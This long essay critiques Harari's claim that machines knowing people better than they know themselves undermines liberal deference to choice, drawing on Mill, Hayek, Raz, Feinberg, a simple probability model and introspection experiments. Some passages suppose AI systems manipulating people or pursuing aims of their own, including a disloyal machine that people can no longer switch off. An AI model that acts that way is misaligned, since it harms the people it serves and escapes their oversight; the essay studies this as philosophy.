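# The "hackable human" thesis and the threat to liberal autonomy

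## The thesis and its steps

The hackable human thesis is the claim that machines can know people better than people know themselves, and that this makes people steerable and ends the case for deferring to their choices. Its best-known advocate is Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian and the author of *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *Nexus*, who has argued for versions of it since 2016. He uses it to challenge liberalism in the broad sense, the tradition behind elections, free markets and individual rights. Deference to choice is central to that tradition. It means letting a competent adult's decision about her own life stand, even when others think it mistaken. Defenders of deference often appeal to autonomy, which means governing one's life by motives and reasons that are one's own.

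Harari gives the computing term "hacking" a fairly definite sense. In *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, a 2018 WIRED interview, Nicholas Thompson asked him what it means to hack a human being. Harari answered that it means understanding what happens in a person's body, brain and mind well enough to predict what she will do. He added that whoever can do that can usually also manipulate, control and even replace her. The word "usually" is an important qualification, because predicting what a person will do is a different ability from influencing it.

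### Five premises

Harari argues mostly through stories and examples, but the reasoning under them comes down to five premises:

1. Liberal institutions treat the individual's feelings as the final authority.
2. People know themselves poorly.
3. A machine with enough data about a person can know her better than she knows herself.
4. Authority over her decisions therefore passes to the machine.
5. Whoever holds the better model of her can also steer her.

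Harari's fullest account of the claim about feelings is historical. In *Homo Deus*, a Carnegie Council talk on his book of the same name, Harari (2017) described a medieval Europe in which people looked to God, scripture and priests to learn who should rule and how to live. Over the last two or three centuries, humanism moved that authority inside the person. Elections depend on what voters feel and think, and markets on the assumption that the customer is always right. If two men love each other and harm nobody, a humanist sees nothing wrong in it, whatever is written in the Bible. He thinks authority is now moving again, to data and the companies that process it, and he calls the worldview in which this move is welcome "dataism".

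The blog post *On Dataism* quotes a 2016 Financial Times essay in which Harari explains why feelings deserved this authority. Natural selection had refined them over millions of years, so they were the best method available for making decisions, and no outside system could hope to understand them better. On this account, the reason for deferring to feelings disappears once a better method exists. Many liberals would offer a broader defence. Someone who also defers for other reasons, as John Stuart Mill did, has a position that is weakened less if a machine turns out to be more accurate.

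Harari argues that people know themselves poorly, citing ordinary regret and his own life. People choose what to study or whom to marry, he says, and ten years later call the decision stupid. Regret is weak evidence, because a marriage can fail through bad luck or because two people changed, even if both knew what they wanted when they married. His personal example is better. He told Thompson that he realised he was gay only at 21 and has wondered ever since how he could have missed it for five or six years.

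Harari gives several examples to support the claim that machines can do better. Amazon recommends books from a customer's past purchases, and its Kindle records which pages she reads slowly and where she gives up. With face recognition, the device could also register when she laughs or gets bored. With biometric sensors, which Harari said in 2017 were five to ten years away, it could register how each sentence affects her blood pressure. By the end of *War and Peace*, he says, Amazon would know her personality type and how to trigger her emotions. *Big data, Google and the end of free will* (Harari 2016), an essay in the Financial Times, had used the medical case of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose genetic test in 2013 revealed a dangerous mutation. That is probably his most convincing example of a calculation beating a feeling, but the test revealed a fact about her body, not how she weighed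 the risk of cancer against the drawbacks of surgery.

Google Maps is the standard illustration of authority passing to a machine. A driver feels she should turn right, the app directs her left, and after a few traffic jams she learns to follow the app. In another 2018 interview, Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*, Harari adds that after a couple of years she no longer knows her own city, so she has kept the authority in theory but lost it in practice. He is mostly predicting that people *will* hand over authority. It takes a further argument to show that they *should*, or that anyone else may stop deferring to them if they don't. The driver also still chooses her destination, whereas an app that decided whom she should marry would be choosing her ends as well as the route to them.

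Harari illustrated steering to the Carnegie audience with a hypothetical election. A company that knew which 100,000 people in Pennsylvania were undecided, and what to tell each of them, could decide who becomes president, he said, and Facebook had the data to do it. He said he was not accusing Facebook of anything, and he called all the scenarios in the talk possibilities, not forecasts.

### The Davos equation

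In January 2020 Harari compressed the thesis into a formula for the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos. Harari (2020), in *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, gives it as:

B × C × D = AHH!

B stands for biological knowledge, C for computing power, D for data, and AHH for the ability to hack humans. Harari told the meeting that an outsider with enough of the first three could know a person's personality type, political views, sexual preferences, mental weaknesses, and deepest fears and hopes.

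Nobody has units for these quantities, so the formula cannot produce a number, but it does claim that the terms multiply. If they were added, a secret police force with huge archives and no computers could score highly on its archives alone. In a product, one factor near zero pulls the result toward zero. This fits Harari's explanation that neither the Gestapo nor the KGB could hack millions of people because nobody then had enough biological knowledge, computing power or data. Multiplication also increases the effect of each term as the others grow. One extra unit of data adds B × C to the total, so the same biometric bracelet is more useful to an owner with faster computers and better brain science. Doubling all three terms increases the result eightfold.

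Taken literally, the formula has two problems. The product has no upper limit, although predictive accuracy does. A machine that already predicts a choice correctly every time gains nothing from more data, and if the choice depends partly on chance, accuracy stops improving before it reaches that level. The formula also makes biological knowledge indispensable, yet the algorithms of Facebook, Google, Netflix, Amazon and Alibaba, which Harari lists in the same speech as already holding authority, work largely from records of what people click, watch and buy. Counting statistical patterns in behaviour as biological knowledge would save the formula, but it would also make B harder to distinguish from D.

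### Delegation and steering

Harari's Davos speech describes two ways people might lose control of their lives, and either could happen without the other. In delegation, people hand a decision to a machine or follow its advice without weighing it. In steering, someone else sets a target and changes what people choose or want to move them toward it. Delegation doesn't require anyone to have such a target. Harari argued that even if humanity prevents digital dictatorships, authority will still shift to algorithms simply because people rely on them for more and more decisions.

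Some of his examples fit neither route. He imagines a North Korea where everyone wears a bracelet that detects anger during the leader's speeches. The bracelet lets the police punish a feeling but does not change it. When a bank refuses a loan "because the computer says no", the bank, not the applicant, has delegated the decision.

Harari says in nearly every version of the argument that delegation requires only a machine that beats the average human being, not a perfect one. Suppose a person chooses well in 55 of 100 decisions of some kind, and a machine would choose well in 60. She does better by always obeying the machine than by never obeying it, even though it is wrong 40 times, sometimes absurdly. Listing the machine's blunders therefore does not refute the argument.

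The machine's better average can still hide decisions in which she does better. Suppose that in 20 of those 100 decisions she knows things about herself that the machine has no access to, and she gets 18 right to the machine's 8. In the other 80 she gets 37 right to its 52. The totals are still 55 and 60, but if she can tell which cases are which and overrules the machine only in those 20, she gets 70 right. The machine's better average is a reason to consult it, but a reason to obey it without weighing its advice only if she can't recognise the cases where she does better. It is also harder to learn who is better at some decisions than at others. Users can see whether Google Maps was right within the hour, many times a month, but nobody marries often enough to build up a comparable record or sees how the other marriage would have gone.

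Harari told Thompson that the real key is whether somebody can understand you better than you understand yourself, but steering people often takes less understanding than that. A campaign can win votes knowing only that undecided Pennsylvanians respond somewhat better to one message than to another, without understanding any of them better than they understand themselves. A machine might also understand someone thoroughly but have no way to influence her.

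### Four things a machine might know

Harari shifts freely between several meanings of "knows you better than you know yourself," and at least four need separating. "Know" here means only that the machine's estimate is accurate, regardless of what, if anything, goes on inside it.

1. Her next choice: what she will click, buy, watch or vote for in a given situation. The test is what she then does.
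2. Her traits: lasting characteristics such as personality, political views or sexual orientation. The usual test is a questionnaire, her own statements, or her conduct over a long time.
3. Her later satisfaction: how content she will be with a choice once she is living with its results. The test is to ask her then.
4. What she would endorse on reflection: the desires and choices she would approve of after informed thought about them. No direct test exists, because people seldom go through that much reflection and there is no agreed point at which it is complete.

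Harari sometimes adds a person's present emotion to the four items above. In the Nautilus interview, he imagines sensors that score someone's anger at 6.8 out of 10 while she sincerely denies being angry. Such a reading matters to the argument mainly as evidence about those four items.

The four steps can occur separately. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who took part in the WIRED interview, described opening YouTube to watch one video and realizing three hours later that he was still watching. The recommender had predicted each next choice very well, but it was built to keep him on the screen and had no use for information about what he really wanted from life. Harris contrasted this with a version of YouTube that would tell the user to meditate for two hours, then come back and say what he really wanted from life, and would then find him the perfect ukulele lesson.

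Harari's own examples mostly involve predicting a person's next choice or identifying a trait. In one, the Kindle detects what a reader will like. He also thinks an eye-tracking program could have told him at 14 that he was gay, by following where he looked when a man and a woman in swimsuits appeared on television. In the same interview, he imagines Coca-Cola using that knowledge to show him an advertisement with a shirtless man, while Pepsi shows him the usual woman in a bikini. The next morning he buys Coke and believes he chose freely. This story requires only knowledge of one trait and a targeted advertisement that works.

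A person has reason to follow a machine's advice on what to study or whom to marry only if it can predict, at least roughly, how satisfied she will be later or what she would endorse. Skill at guessing her next click is poor evidence that it can do so. A machine could therefore predict people well enough to steer them and still give bad advice. In that case, the liberal reason for deferring to people's choices would still hold, but those choices would be more open to manipulation.

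### From sensors to words

Between 2016 and 2020 the thesis centred on the body. Harari closes *Homo Deus* by asking how private and political life will change once intelligent but unfeeling algorithms understand people better than people understand themselves. Calum Chace quotes the passage in a review in *Week Three*. In the 2018 interviews, around the publication of *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, Harari described fear, anger and love as biochemical processes that a machine could diagnose the way a doctor diagnoses flu. He told Thompson that AI was getting too much attention relative to biotechnology, because hacking human beings requires knowledge of biology.

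Chatbots shifted the thesis's emphasis from individuals to a system that people share. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Harari wrote in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, an essay for The Economist, that AI had hacked "the operating system of our civilisation" by learning to manipulate and generate language. *Nexus*, his history of information networks, followed in 2024. The IMF's podcast about the book, *Yuval Noah Harari on Human Evolution and the AI Revolution* (2024), raises the question of what happens to trust and cooperation, which grow out of shared stories, when humans no longer write those stories. In *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for El País, Harari confirmed to Jiménez Barca (2026) that the book's essential point is that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it makes decisions and invents things by itself. The machine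 may therefore steer people toward aims of its own, whereas in the older version of the thesis a corporation or a government always held the model.

By 2026 Harari's argument was largely about machine-generated words rather than sensors. At Davos that January, he said that every verbal thought used to come from a human mind and predicted that "most of the words in our minds will originate in a machine", according to the transcript with Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). InternetUA's *Харарі попередив про нову загрозу ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, covers a lecture he gave at Oxford later that year. He compared the change to furniture-making, which machines now mostly do, and said that machine-made thoughts are not bad in themselves but become dangerous if people identify with them, because machines then control who those people think they are. Video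 Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, a summary of the lecture, adds that he expects AI systems to move from capturing attention to building intimacy by convincingly simulating love.

This argument differs from the one about sensors, though their conclusions sound similar. It doesn't require the machine to know anybody better than she knows herself, since a writer can fill a reader's head with phrases without knowing anything about her. Its weak point is also different, because steering people means moving them toward a particular goal, and words from many competing machines may influence them heavily without pushing them in any one direction. Harari would presumably reply that the machines are agents, or that a few firms own them (at Davos he said they would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States). Either reply would need its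 own evidence.

The role of feelings in Harari's argument has also changed. In 2017 he expected the sensors to read people's feelings and the company to exploit them. In 2026 he looks for what is left of humanity in non-verbal feeling. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports that he told the audience at a London event in October that the key question for everyone is "what am I beyond the words?" The two positions are consistent, since reading a feeling is not the same as having one. But retreating to feelings offers little safety if the earlier claims about sensors were right.

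### Niker's objection to the picture of hacking

Fay Niker, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, answered the WIRED interview in *"Hackable" Humans and the Need for Philosophy*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere. Harari had blamed the present trouble partly on outdated eighteenth-century ideas of a free inner self. Niker replies that the word "hacking" brings those ideas back. To hack a system is to get into it without authorisation, so the metaphor implies that a person is rational and autonomous until someone breaks in from outside. It also suggests that the cure is security, such as the "antivirus for the brain" that Harari recommends. Niker would start instead from the view that people are social creatures whose agency always depends on their surroundings. She also wonders who holds the view Harari attacks, given that philosophers have spent decades on bounded rationality,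 manipulation and the social side of autonomy.

She also argues that human beings were always open to this kind of influence, so "we are now hackable animals" is not a discovery about human nature. The change, in her view, is that certain actors now have the knowledge and the means to exert it. She considers this a question of power and proposes calling Harari's "philosophical crisis" a political one, though she allows that talk of hacking has some short-term use in rallying people around the issue.

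Harari more or less agrees with Niker about the history. He told Thompson that the belief in unhackable choice "was never true" and had merely done little harm while nobody had the technology. Harris's contribution to the interview also supports Niker. He pointed out that lawyers and psychotherapists also learn things that could ruin a client, and that the law deals with this by binding them to serve the client's interest, not by making the client harder to read. Part of Niker's criticism doesn't apply to the newer argument about words, because that argument starts from a mind already full of other people's language.

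Niker's amendment looks right as an account of steering. It helps less with delegation, which involves no hacking and need not involve any abuse of power. If an honest company offered a machine that chose better than people did, and they followed it until they could no longer choose without it, whether they had lost anything that mattered would be a philosophical question that good regulation would not settle.

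## Why liberals defer to personal choice

If people followed an honest, accurate machine until they could no longer choose without it, whether they had lost anything would depend on why their choices deserved deference. Harari's first premise gives one reason, which is that feelings were the best guide available and no one else could read them. Some liberals have argued something close to this, and a machine that guided people better than their feelings did would weaken their case. But these and later writers also gave reasons to defer even to someone who often makes bad choices about her own life, and Harari's premise leaves those reasons out.

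### Mill's best judge

John Stuart Mill held in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain an adult to protect other people but not for her own good. Part of his argument was that she cares far more than strangers do about how her life goes, and that even the most ordinary person has means of knowing her own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. Outsiders who overrule her have to rely on "general presumptions" about people. These may be false, and even true ones are easy to misapply without knowing the details of her case.

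A machine with good data about a person would weaken most of Mill's argument, because it would start from her own history rather than from a maxim about what ruins young people. It would still apply patterns learned from others, so someone unlike the people in its data could suffer the misapplication Mill described. Mill's argument also relied on motive, though, and Harari's premise covers only knowledge. Mill's point about caring still holds, because a company that owns the machine has a stake in its own revenue, which may or may not rise when her life goes well.

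Mill also limited the claim to a person's own feelings and circumstances. Other people may well know more than she does about the outside world. Szerletics's *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity* discusses Mill's best-known example, a person about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, an officer may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since he presumably doesn't want to fall in. So under Mill's liberalism, a machine that detects a dangerous mutation in a woman, as Angelina Jolie's genetic test did, should warn her. Harari's argument requires a machine that is also better than she is at judging how much the risk matters to her. Mill offered no measurements to show that people are good at this, and psychologists have since found many cases in which people misjudge what will please them.

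### Hayek's man on the spot

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an attack on central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) extended the argument from one person's feelings to knowledge spread across a whole society. A planner could perhaps gather the best scientific knowledge by appointing good experts, but much useful knowledge consists of passing facts about a particular time and place. A shipper makes a living from knowing which tramp steamers have empty space, and an estate agent from knowing about temporary opportunities. Statistics lose such facts because compilers have to group together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who learns what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices. He also thought that only individuals know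 how much their various ends matter to them.

Fifteen years later Hayek conceded a point that would help Harari's argument. In FEE's *The Case for Freedom* (1960), which prints a passage from his book *The Constitution of Liberty*, he says that if people were omniscient, and knew even their future wants, there would be "little case for liberty".

Harari's machine, however, only has to beat the average person, which requires far less than omniscience. Hayek also thought that liberty makes complete foresight impossible. Free people keep trying things, and new aims appear first in a few people and later spread to many. A model of what people want today can hardly include a want that nobody has formed yet. He suggested that a freedom only one person in a million will use may benefit the majority more than a freedom everyone uses.

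A better-informed machine would refute Hayek's claim that the person on the spot knows most, but not his claim that a society finds out what is worth wanting through free choice. The second claim alone gives the individual little standing of her own, because her freedom then matters mainly for what others may learn from it. Hayek would protect her dull choices too, since nobody can tell in advance which choices will prove fruitful, but a machine that could tell even roughly would weaken that protection.

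Economists have begun to ask what AI does to the 1945 argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafes. Suppose only the manager can hold the knowledge of what her neighbourhood likes. The firm then does better if she also owns the ovens, because her effort to learn local tastes pays off even if she falls out with headquarters. AI can turn that knowledge into data, which headquarters can own. Once it does, central ownership is more efficient whenever

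λ > 1 + 3α

where λ is the factor by which joint direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the share of the uncoordinated return that she could obtain without headquarters. If she could obtain a third of it alone, coordination has to more than double the return. (Central ownership may win below this level too, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary.) A second version of the model limits how many local assets headquarters can process. If it can process only half of them, the required λ doubles, so AI favours central control again when it raises that capacity.

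Some firms centralised in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a fairly good case that Hayek's obstacle is shrinking for shop managers, but their argument applies poorly to a person's own life. A manager and her headquarters produce something together, so it makes sense to ask which arrangement produces more, but a woman choosing a career isn't producing output for a headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that models do worse on rare situations and highly idiosyncratic preferences, although they expect AI to narrow the gap on rare situations over time.

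Daron Acemoglu, in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work* (Khaleej Times, 2023), takes Hayek to imply that even an all-powerful language model could not handle dispersed knowledge. That seems too strong. Hayek objected to statistics, and a system that reads what each person writes about her own situation doesn't have to reduce those details to averages first. Acemoglu's other point, that the companies leading AI development are themselves in the business of centralising information, is harder to answer.

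### Choosing as practice

Mill also argued that choosing develops the person who chooses. He gave three reasons not to follow custom blindly. The people who established it may have had too narrow an experience, or misread it. The custom may be sound in general but wrong for a particular person. And even a sound custom that suits someone does nothing to develop her if she follows it merely because it is the custom. If a machine takes the place of custom, the first two reasons become objections to its accuracy, which a better machine might eventually overcome. The third applies however accurate the machine is. Mill thought that people exercise judgment, foresight and self-control only by choosing, and that these powers weaken without use, as muscles do. Even if a perfectly reliable guide kept someone on a good path without them, he asked, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?"

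Other parts of the same chapter are less help in defending personal choice. Mill compares a life to a coat or a pair of boots, which fits only if it is made to measure or the customer has a whole warehouse to choose from. That is an argument against a government that wants everyone to live alike, but not against a machine that measures each customer separately, as the companies in Harari's examples are supposed to do.

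Thaddeus Pope, who defends some interference even with informed and voluntary choices, counts both the best-judge argument and the developmental value of choice among the four strongest standard objections to his position. But the developmental argument has a large gap, because it protects only choices that develop the person making them. By Mill's account, most of his contemporaries never asked what they preferred, only what people of their station usually did. They would lose little practice if a machine took over those choices. Someone who wanted to maximise practice might even forbid people to use the machine, which would also be paternalism, since it would restrict their choices for their own good.

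### Authorship

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers an argument that depends less on self-improvement. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he describes an autonomous person as part author of her own life, shaping it through successive decisions. To do this, she needs suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. He gives the example of a man trapped in a pit with enough food to stay alive. The man can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but little else. If a machine settled someone's career, marriage and home and left her to choose lunch, her position would be similar, though less confined. Even if the machine chose better than she would have, she would not have made the decisions that shaped her life.

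Raz's own work provides the best material for an objection. He thought autonomy valuable only when people use it to pursue worthwhile things, so the value of authorship does little to protect a bad option. He also held, roughly, that one person has legitimate authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that apply to her by following the first than by relying on her own judgment. This is rather like Harari's fourth premise. Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Authorship therefore protects her only in those matters, and someone has to identify them. They surely include marriage but not the route home, and how to invest for retirement could be classified either way.

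### Sovereignty

Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, tried to give the individual firmer protection by comparing her to a sovereign state. Even if a country governs itself badly, a neighbour that would govern it better has no right to invade. On this view, a machine's ability to run her life better would not justify letting it overrule her. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, his critic Richard Arneson explains that, for criminal law, this principle means harm to which a person voluntarily consents is never a good reason for prohibition.

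The argument then depends on what counts as voluntary. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism, which means protecting people from harmful choices that are not voluntary enough. According to Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Feinberg's conditions for a voluntary choice exclude coercion, ignorance of the relevant facts, a disturbed emotional state, mistaken reasoning and a failure to consider the decision carefully. Few decisions meet all of these conditions, so Feinberg treated voluntariness as a matter of degree. Szerletics points out that Feinberg also let the required degree vary with factors such as the size and risk of the harm, and that nobody can fix the threshold objectively.

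The owner of a machine that has more information than she does could exploit this gap by naming, nearly always, some relevant fact she had overlooked. If overlooking a fact were enough to make her choice involuntary, her sovereignty would shrink with every improvement in the machine. Mill's bridge example suggests a solution. When there is time, her ignorance is a reason to inform her, and only an emergency justifies stopping her first. But this doesn't help with mistaken reasoning, which can persist after she has heard all the facts. Szerletics reports a different objection from Arneson, that Feinberg defends only "personal sovereignty lite", because a person can choose voluntarily on the basis of preferences that she acquired through social indoctrination and that may not really be hers.

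### Respect, and Zangwill's defence of rights

Even a benevolent stranger who takes over a competent adult's decisions seems to insult her, because he implies that he is fit to run her life and she isn't. Begon describes a line of work that holds that paternalism is wrong because it expresses this distrust, and a reply that distrust need not be insulting, since everybody reasons badly some of the time. The reply is stronger when machines make the decisions, because if one machine chose better than everyone, including officials and professors, obeying it would not rank any person above another, just as nobody feels inferior to a neighbour because both use calculators.

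A second account avoids this problem. Others may be right to distrust her judgment, but her autonomy gives them an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on that distrust. A friend who correctly thinks a wedding is a mistake may say so but may not hide the groom's passport. The calculator comparison also leaves out the officials or companies who decide which of the machine's answers to enforce and on whom, and that power does put them above her. The objection from respect is weaker if citizens vote, as equals, to bind everyone including themselves. An outvoted minority could still complain about the majority's power, but nobody would have singled its members out as incompetent.

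In *Yuval Harari on Human Rights and Biology* (2024), Nick Zangwill looks for a basis for such claims in human nature. He is answering *Sapiens*, in which Harari says that liberal rights exist only in people's collective imagination. Zangwill takes rights to be obligations on others not to interfere with a person or treat her merely as a means. Harari argues against such rights by saying that scientists have found no soul, and increasingly hold that hormones, genes and synapses, "rather than" free will, determine behaviour. Zangwill replies that the experiments supposed to disprove free will remain heavily disputed, and that Harari's "rather than" assumes what he needs to prove, because free will might consist of hormones, genes and synapses.

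His positive argument starts from the view that acting freely means thinking about what one ought to believe or do and then acting on the result. If people do this, we would expect them to try to be consistent, because a standard that applies to one case applies to similar ones. He thinks the everyday evidence that they do is overwhelming, and adds research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts conflict. He argues that they would not feel this discomfort unless they regarded inconsistency as a flaw. He cautiously concludes that liberal rights have a basis in biological reality, but admits that the positive case is less decisive than one might wish.

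Zangwill does more to defeat Harari's argument than to establish rights. He doesn't explain why a person's ability to reason with standards obliges others to leave her alone. He also says that some monkeys and apes show dissonance, and few liberals would infer that a monkey has liberal rights. Still, accurate machines don't threaten the foundation he has picked. A woman who weighs her reasons and gets the answer wrong has used the ability as much as one who gets it right, and she may have reasoned her way to her answer even if a machine predicted it.

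He is less persuasive in answering the worry that rights are a recent Western idea. He suggests that people everywhere have believed that somebody has liberal rights, if only their own tribe or, at the extreme, themselves, and that only extending those rights to everyone is new. But a person can put himself first without believing that anyone owes him anything.

### Distrust, and First's reply

Mill wrote that the strongest argument against public interference in private conduct, stronger than the best-judge argument, is that the public will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. On matters that concern only the individual, he thought a majority "quite as likely to be wrong as right", because it often considers only its own preferences. His examples include the Puritans, who suppressed music and theatre wherever they had the power. The argument holds even if the individual is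 a poor judge of her own good, as long as whoever would decide instead is worse or is serving someone else.

A 2017 Econlib blog post replies to Hayek that the case for liberty would survive even if everyone knew everyone's future wants, because a government that knew exactly what people wanted would not necessarily give it to them. An essay in American Affairs makes a related point about algorithms. The early liberals wanted to replace personal authority with rules because they expected people in authority to abuse it. Algorithmic decisions look like rules, so liberals tend to trust them, but often even the programmers can't explain a particular result. That makes it hard for anyone to challenge the decision or the people responsible for it.

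Daniel First also starts from distrust. As a master's student in data science at Columbia University, he answered *Homo Deus* with an essay in the journal AI & Society, *Will big data algorithms dismantle the foundations of liberalism?* (2018). He argues that people will not let algorithms make their life decisions, because they have no reason to trust companies with their own aims. In Columbia University's interview *Daniel First: Data Science for Life Decisions*, he gives the example of Facebook, which personalises the news feed so that people spend more time on the site. He adds that an algorithm can serve the wrong goal even when nobody is greedy. For example, a hockey league asked a friend of his for the optimal schedule without saying whether it should minimise the players' travel, maximise revenue or please the fans.

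First gives a good reason for people to be wary, but that doesn't support his prediction that they will be. Drivers follow Google Maps, even though a company with its own aims runs it, because they can see that it gets them where they're going. Their trust in the map may also lead them to trust a career adviser that has no similar track record.

He next argues that many life decisions are too particular to model. Algorithms do well at short-term predictions about stable things, such as whether a customer will close a bank account within a year. Whether someone will be happy as a doctor ten years from now depends on her family and friends, and on how she and society change. This was probably a better objection in 2018, when such a model needed many records of similar cases. A language model can take a written account of one person's circumstances, though its forecast may still be poor. The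 deeper problem is that the would-be doctor faces the same uncertainty. Harari's argument requires only that the machine predict better than she can, and First mostly shows that the prediction is hard for anyone.

First expects people to use algorithms as aids that point out relevant options and information they might have missed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later proposed something similar, which he calls "choice engines". First also argues that liberalism as a political system would survive even if computers could make many of our decisions. That seems right if liberalism rests at least partly on authorship, sovereignty, respect or distrust, but doubtful if it rests entirely on the individual's superior knowledge. He takes from Harari the question of why the state should let a fallible parent choose a school if Google knows where the child would flourish. This example is less threatening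 to liberalism than it looks, because the parent is deciding for someone else, and Mill's principle never gave people the same freedom over others as over themselves.

### When would overruling her do better?

The force of the distrust argument depends on some quantities that a simple calculation can separate. Suppose that a person picks what is best by her own standards with probability h. A loyal machine, one that aims at her standards, picks it with probability m. A self-serving machine, one that aims at its owner's profit, picks it with probability r. Nobody can be sure which kind she is dealing with, but the probability that the machine is loyal is q. Overruling her does better on average only if

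qm + (1 − q)r > h

or, as long as m is greater than r,

q > (h − r) / (m − r)

With h = 0.6, m = 0.8 and r = 0.3, the right-hand side is 0.3/0.5, so q must exceed 0.6. A loyal machine is much better than she is, but letting the machine overrule her would be a mistake if there were only an even chance that it was loyal.

Better technology doesn't necessarily make the requirement easier to meet. If m rises to 0.9 and nothing else changes, q has to exceed only 0.5. But knowledge that helps a loyal machine serve her can also help a self-serving one exploit her. If r falls to 0.1 at the same time, the required q is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, slightly higher than before m rose. In the extreme case of Hayek's omniscience, a loyal machine is always right (m = 1) and a hostile one might never let her have what is best (r = 0). The condition then becomes q > h, which means the machine has to be more likely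 to be loyal than she is to be right.

The argument from distrust fails, however, when even the self-serving machine would choose better than she would. A navigation company earns more if drivers arrive quickly, so r might be 0.7 against her 0.6, and the machine would be the better bet even if she distrusted the company's motives. Distrust is also a weaker ground than sovereignty because it can stop being justified. Independent audits, or a legal duty to serve the user like the one lawyers owe their clients, could raise q above the threshold.

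Overruling people is also riskier than the averages suggest. If a million people in this position are left alone, about 600,000 choose well. If a single machine with q = 0.7 overrules them all, the average rises to 650,000, but there is a 70 percent chance of 800,000 good choices and a 30 percent chance of only 300,000. Individuals make scattered mistakes, whereas a disloyal machine works against everyone at once, possibly after they have lost the power to switch it off. A cautious society could reasonably demand a q well above 0.6.

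So far choosing has counted only as a means of getting the best option. Mill's individuality and Raz's authorship imply that it has some value of its own. Call that value v, on a scale where getting the best option is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0. Leaving the decision to her is now worth h + v, and overruling her does better only if

q > (h + v − r) / (m − r)

With the original numbers and v = 0.1, q must exceed 0.8. With v = 0.2, q would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so even a machine certain to be loyal could do no better than letting her choose. In general, overruling her brings no gain if choosing is worth at least m − h, the loyal machine's advantage. Presumably v differs between decisions. It may be close to zero for the route to the airport and very large for marriage, which would explain why a person who happily follows an app's directions would resent an app choosing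 her spouse.

Feinberg would reject this calculation because he doesn't treat sovereignty as a large v. In *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, Grill (2010) interprets him as holding that a person's own good can't count at all as a reason to restrict her liberty, so the machine may not overrule her for her own good even if m = 1 and q = 1. Grill thinks this is unreasonable, partly because it would sometimes require others to let people severely harm themselves by accident. Giving v a finite value avoids that result, but then a good enough machine can outweigh it. If h is 0.6 and v is 0.2, a machine that was certainly loyal and right 90 percent of the time would justify overruling her.

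## How well people know what they want

The worked examples of overruling someone were based on the assumption that she picks what is best by her own standards 60 percent of the time. Nobody has measured how often people do this in life generally. Psychologists have measured something narrower, the accuracy of introspection, which means examining one's own mind to find out what one thinks, feels or wants. Their experiments are better evidence than Harari's examples that people know themselves poorly.

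That evidence concerns three separate failures. A person may not know why she chose something, what she will enjoy, or what she wants now. Someone who can't explain why she loves the sea may still be right that she wants to live beside it, and someone who is right that she wants a sports car may be wrong about how much she will enjoy it. Harari's late realisation that he was gay is an example of the third failure, which experimenters have done least to demonstrate.

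### Reasons for choosing

The classic evidence that people misreport the reasons for their choices comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by chose which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the interviewer raised it. In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", which was expected to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the average frequency of the expected answers doubled from 10 to 20 percent. The students remembered the word pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was well known or that their mothers used it.

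Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them, which an outsider can do just as well. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job applicant's file in which they varied five details, such as whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Women read the file, rated the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Other people guessed the effects without seeing a file. Both groups were nearly perfect when judging the effects on ratings of the applicant's intelligence, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98 between their answers and the true effects. For ratings of how much the readers liked her, the readers' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders did about equally badly.

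These results are weaker than their fame suggests. The correlations compare group averages across only five details, so they can't show whether any individual reader was right about herself. Nisbett and Wilson also admit they picked situations largely because they expected people to be wrong, though they say they were bad at predicting which influences would matter. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that their review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have been responding to what the experimenters seemed to expect. A shopper might also hesitate to tell a stranger that she judged stockings by their place on a table.

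More importantly for Harari's argument, Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. But some experiments they describe come closer to showing that people can be unaware of what they are feeling. In an experiment by Valins and Ray, people with a fear of snakes heard a fake recording of their own heartbeat, which sped up when a slide warned of an electric shock but stayed steady at pictures of snakes. They then went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless, yet they didn't report being less afraid. Perhaps their fear had fallen without their noticing. But their reports may have been accurate, and they may have gone closer because they trusted the false heartbeat over their own feelings.

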